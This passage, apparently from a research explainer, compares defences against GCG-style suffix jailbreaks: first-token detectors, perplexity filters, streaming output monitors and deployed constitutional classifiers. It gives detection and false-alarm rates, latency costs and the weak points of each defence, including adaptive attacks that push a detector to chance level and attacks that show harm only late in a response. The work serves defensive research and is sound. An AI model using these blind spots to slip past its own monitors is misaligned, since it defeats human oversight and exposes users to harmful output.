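| SPD | GPT-4 | 60.0% | 10.0%, 9.0% |
| SPD | GPT-4o-mini | 96.3% | 16.5%, 10.8% |
| FJD | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.1% | 2.4% |
| FJD | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 97.5% | 5.9% |
| FJD | Guanaco-7B | 90.2% | 11.2% |
| FJD | Guanaco-13B | 65.6% | 25.9% |
| FJD | Vicuna-7B | 62.1% | 27.8% |
| FJD | Vicuna-13B | 65.8% | 18.7% |

The GPT-4 figure comes from only 15 attacks. For the GPT models, Candogan and colleagues could see only the top five probabilities at each position, so they used 25 positions instead of five.

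Both detectors work very well on Llama 2, but FJD does poorly on Vicuna. Without its adjustments to the request and the scores, or with only the score adjustment (temperature), first-token confidence on Vicuna-7B tends to be higher for attacks than for harmless requests, the opposite of the pattern FJD uses to detect attacks. Chen and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a random attack looks more suspicious than a random harmless request, where guessing gives 0.5. With only the temperature adjustment, the AUC was 0.99 on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.03 on Vicuna-7B, where confidence was almost always higher for the attack.

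GCG's objective makes this less surprising, since the search rewards a high probability for "Sure". On a model with stronger safety training, refusals may keep some of the probability even when the attack works, which would keep confidence low. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. If they are right, low confidence partly reflects the model's remaining resistance, and the method works best on the models that are already hardest to attack. SPD can detect attacks on Vicuna because its classifier learns the whole pattern of probabilities instead of assuming that attacks lower confidence, but it also flags about one harmless request in eight.

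A perplexity filter is much simpler than FJD and does better against GCG on most of these models. It measures how improbable the prompt's text is and ignores the response. In the same tests, it detected 95% to 99% of GCG prompts on all six models and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of harmless ones. GCG suffixes are easy to detect in the prompt because they are gibberish. The case for inspecting first-token probabilities is stronger for attacks written in readable language, which perplexity filters tend to miss.

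### When the opening looks normal

An opening can look normal to a reader even when the probabilities behind it are unusual. To test this, Candogan and colleagues asked Vicuna to start its answers to harmless requests with "Sure, here is", which it did 96.5% of the time. SPD's false-positive rate fell from 11.8% to 0.5%, whereas it should have risen if SPD were reacting to those words.

A first-token detector can't recognise an attack if the probabilities look normal too. Attackers who know the detector may be able to make them look normal. Chen and colleagues tested FJD against such an attacker on Vicuna-7B, and its AUC fell to 0.48, about the same as guessing. A similar test of SPD on Llama 2 produced no successful suffix in 500 search steps, although a longer search might have.

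What counts as normal also depends on the training examples. On Vicuna, an SPD classifier trained only on GCG detected 98% of GCG attacks but none from AutoDAN, an attack that adds readable text before the request. Training only on AutoDAN gave the reverse result. SPD can also flag harmless requests that are unlike its training examples. On Vicuna, it flagged 67.6% of harmless coding tasks, but only 8.6% after Candogan and colleagues added 200 such tasks to its training data. On Llama 2, the rate was 0.2% before they were added.

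SPD improved as it used more positions, but only up to about the fifth. Candogan and colleagues attribute this to the prompt's declining influence on later predictions. The result is weak evidence that suffixes act only on the opening. Later positions could carry the suffix's influence but repeat information that the classifier already has, or the classifier could need more examples to learn from them. The comparison is also between different requests with different responses, so it doesn't isolate the suffix's effect as D_t does.

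### When harm comes late or the model reasons first

A first-token detector can block a response whose harmful part would have come much later, but only if the attack disturbed the opening. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response that starts by explaining why poaching is illegal and damaging, then switches at the word "However" to a guide for would-be poachers. The paper's dataset contains 12,677 responses to harmful prompts and 160 harmful responses to prompts with no harmful intent. In those 160 cases there was no attack for SPD or FJD to detect. *SafeDecoding* has a similar limit, because a response that it steers into a cautious first sentence could still turn harmful later.

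None of the three studies tested a model that reasons before it answers. On such a model, the first token probably reveals much less. Liu and colleagues found that their reasoning models nearly always began with one of four words, so the model may assign "Okay" the same probability with or without an attack. Steering the first two tokens would change the start of the reasoning, perhaps hundreds of tokens before the model commits to an answer.

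The software could instead check the first tokens of the final answer. The model does choose between "Sure" and "I cannot" there, but its reasoning may already have settled the choice. If a suffix had led the reasoning to conclude that the request was harmless, the model would probably be confident in its first token, and FJD would not flag the answer. SPD's classifier would need new training examples from that position, and it isn't known whether answers to attacks would differ enough from harmless answers for the classifier to tell them apart.

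### Monitors that learn from partial responses

A streaming monitor avoids some of these problems by checking the response as the model writes it. It has to classify unfinished text, and classifiers trained on complete responses are bad at this. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on complete responses and then ran it on partial ones. It caught 98.4% of harmful responses but also flagged 36.8% of harmless ones. Their Streaming Content Monitor, built on the same model, caught 97.2% of harmful responses and flagged 2.3% of harmless ones.

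The Streaming Content Monitor gives every token a harm score. To label individual tokens for training, Li and colleagues first had a language model mark the harmful sentences in each response. They then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful and everything else as harmless. If folding paper cranes were forbidden, "start", "square" and "sheet" in "Start with a square sheet" would count as harmful, and "with" and "a" would not. This method is crude, but it worked better than the two alternatives they tried.

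During training, a second scorer judges the response as a whole. The training minimises

L = α L_tok + (1 − α) L_hol + β L_logic

The first term measures errors on single tokens and the second measures errors on whole responses. The third makes the two kinds of judgement agree. If c_hol is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful, and c_tok is the highest score of any token in it, then

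L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol c_tok)

This penalty is about 1.7 when c_hol is 0.9 and c_tok is 0.1, and falls to about 0.1 when c_tok rises to 0.9. The monitor therefore can't classify a response as harmful without flagging at least one token, and it learns to flag tokens using information about how responses turn out. After training, the developer discards the whole-response scorer, and the monitor stops a response as soon as it has scored k tokens as harmful.

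The monitor detected about 50% of harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, it needed the first 18% of the tokens. Harmful responses in the dataset average about 415 words, so 18% is about 75 words, or 100 tokens. By token 200, the monitor would have stopped most responses of that length.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the response at the end of each sentence instead of each token. It also splits text at commas, so these "sentences" are chunks that average only about ten tokens. The monitor was trained on some 56,000 full and partial conversations. For each harmful response, annotations mark the first sentence that contains evidence of harm. Versions cut off before that sentence are labelled "safe", and versions cut off up to three chunks later are labelled "unsafe", which teaches the monitor when to change its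 judgement. On the WildGuardTest benchmark, this training raised the share of harmful responses caught within two chunks from 61.3% to 88.7%.

SentGuard read about 5% to 27% of a response before making its decision, depending on the benchmark. Yu and colleagues also report how many tokens each early stop saved, which allows a rough estimate of how many the monitor had read. If it read a share s of the response and stopping saved n tokens, it had read about ns/(1 − s) tokens.

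| Benchmark | Share of response read | Tokens saved | Tokens read (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.7% | 64 | 23 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.7% | 90 | 21 |
| StreamSafe | 9.0% | 164 | 16 |
| XSTest | 7.2% | 253 | 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.7% | 451 | 22 |

The shares differ almost sixfold, mostly because the responses differed in length. SentGuard decided after roughly 20 tokens on every benchmark, a span barely longer than the opening and restated request that GCG targets.

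It may be able to decide so early partly because it reads the user's request as well as the response. Its instructions tell it to judge only the response, but a harmful request followed by "Sure, here is how to" is already strong evidence of harm. The Streaming Content Monitor also reads the request, so neither set of results shows that harm can be detected that early from the response alone.

Neither study reports results for suffix attacks. Li and colleagues used an existing safety dataset and an uncensored model's answers to jailbreak-style prompts. Yu and colleagues used simulated harmful requests and public safety conversations. Their results may not carry over to suffixes. A suffix would be part of the monitor's input, and the gibberish might cause errors. A safety-trained model under attack also sometimes starts to comply and then refuses, as in "Sure, I'll help you. I cannot", which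 an uncensored model is unlikely to do. A monitor that decides after 20 tokens might therefore stop a response that was about to become a refusal anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment*, whose probe checks the model's internal states every 25 tokens, is one of the few streaming defences tested on GCG.

### A deployed classifier

Anthropic uses streaming classifiers in its commercial systems. In early 2025, its researchers wrote that their output classifiers "support streaming prediction" (quoted on Willison's blog). At each point in the response, these classifiers estimated how harmful the complete output would be. A separate classifier checked the input.

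Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, from January 2026, describes changing this design to use a single "exchange" classifier, which reads the output together with the input because an output that looks harmless alone can be recognisably harmful next to the request that produced it. Cunningham et al. (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that the new system uses a fortieth of the compute of a basic exchange classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing by people trying to break it, no attack obtained answers as detailed as an undefended model's to all eight target questions.

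That test measured what attackers finally obtained, so it doesn't show how early the classifier stopped them. An exchange classifier can in principle act sooner than one that reads only the output, because it can read the request before the response begins. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also uses linear probes on the model's internal states, so how long a suffix keeps those states altered could matter directly for the probes.

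### Delay, false alarms and text already shown

Checks on the opening add little delay. *SafeDecoding* made generation 3% slower on Llama 2 and 7% slower on Vicuna, and FJD added about half a percent on Llama 2. A monitor that runs throughout the response could add much more delay, but most of its work can happen while the model is writing. SentGuard holds back each chunk until it has checked it, while the model writes the next one. A check takes about 36 milliseconds, so it finishes before the next ten-token chunk is written as long as the model writes fewer than about 280 tokens per second.

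In simulations with an average response of 160 tokens, this arrangement added 36 milliseconds in total at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, and about 100 milliseconds at 320 tokens per second. Pausing the model for every check would have added 576 milliseconds.

False alarms are a bigger problem, because attacks are presumably rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that flags 12% of harmless requests, as SPD does on Vicuna, would raise about 1,200 false alarms for each attack. A system that refuses 0.05% of all traffic would refuse about five of the same 10,000 requests.

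Continuous monitors also have more chances to raise a false alarm. Averaged over the five benchmarks, SentGuard wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe responses at some point. With 16 checks per response, that would be an error rate of about 0.5% per check if the errors were independent. At that rate, a safe response with 100 chunks would have a 38% chance of a false alarm. The real increase should be slower, because each check rereads most of the same text and errors will tend to coincide. But long answers are still likely to trigger more false alarms than the benchmark responses did.

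Developers can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but users then see more text before a response is stopped. When Li and colleagues raised the number of harmful tokens needed to stop a response from 1 to 10, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful responses caught fell from about 99% to 91%. Their monitor runs alongside the stream, so unless the software holds text back, users see on average the first 18% of a harmful response before the monitor stops it. SentGuard uses a buffer to keep unchecked text off the screen, but it can't retract earlier chunks that seemed safe when it released them.

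How much this matters depends on what the user has seen. Twenty tokens that only restate the request reveal nothing useful, but 75 words might contain most of a concise answer.

If the provider hides the model's reasoning from the user, a monitor can read it and stop the response before any of the answer appears. On StreamSafe, a benchmark that includes reasoning as well as answers, SentGuard caught 89.8% of harmful cases within two chunks, presumably while the model was still reasoning. A reasoning phase could therefore make a continuous monitor more effective, even if it makes a first-token check less informative.

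### What each view predicts

The table compares the three views' predictions for suffix attacks. The first-token check steers the response and then lets the model continue. The second kind inspects only the first k tokens.

| View | First-token check | Check that stops after k tokens | Continuous monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suffix only has to change the opening | A corrected opening should keep the response safe | Should be enough once k covers the opening, unless harm starts late for some other reason | Should add little protection against suffixes |
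| The suffix alters the model's state before the response | The response may return to compliance, because the altered states stay in the cache | A response that is refusing at token k could still turn harmful while those states have influence | Could catch later relapses, but a monitor that reads internal states may find them altered |
| The suffix keeps acting through the response | The response may return to compliance while the suffix is in context | A response that is refusing at token k could turn harmful at any later point | Needed until the end, and the suffix could affect internal states at every check |

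The predictions in the first column differ only because the model keeps generating text after the check. If the software blocks the response as soon as it detects an attack, all three views predict the same result. The second view also suggests acting on the template tokens, as the damping defence from Ben-Tov's group does, instead of on the first word.

*SafeDecoding*'s GCG results on Vicuna and Llama 2 favour the first row, since steering two tokens was nearly always enough. The relapses in 31 of 250 responses fit the other two rows, though they could have happened without any suffix.

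The choice between the views matters much less for a monitor that reads only the text of the response. Its score at token t is a function of the response so far, m(y₍≤t₎), and doesn't take the suffix as an input. If two attacks produce the same text, the monitor stops both at the same token, even if one suffix acted only on the opening and the other acted at every step. Detection depends on when the harm becomes visible in the text. If the response opens with "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane", the harm is visible within about ten tokens. If it begins with the history of paper and reaches the first fold only at token 150, a check that stops at token 100 will miss the harm on any of the three views.

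How far into a response the suffix's influence lasts affects how many responses are still harmful when the monitor decides. In the earlier invented example, 13% of compliant responses would still be complying after 100 tokens if the suffix had no late influence, and 61% if it did. After 20 tokens, about when SentGuard decides, the figures would be 67% and 90%, so a monitor that acts this early would have to stop most of the responses in both cases.
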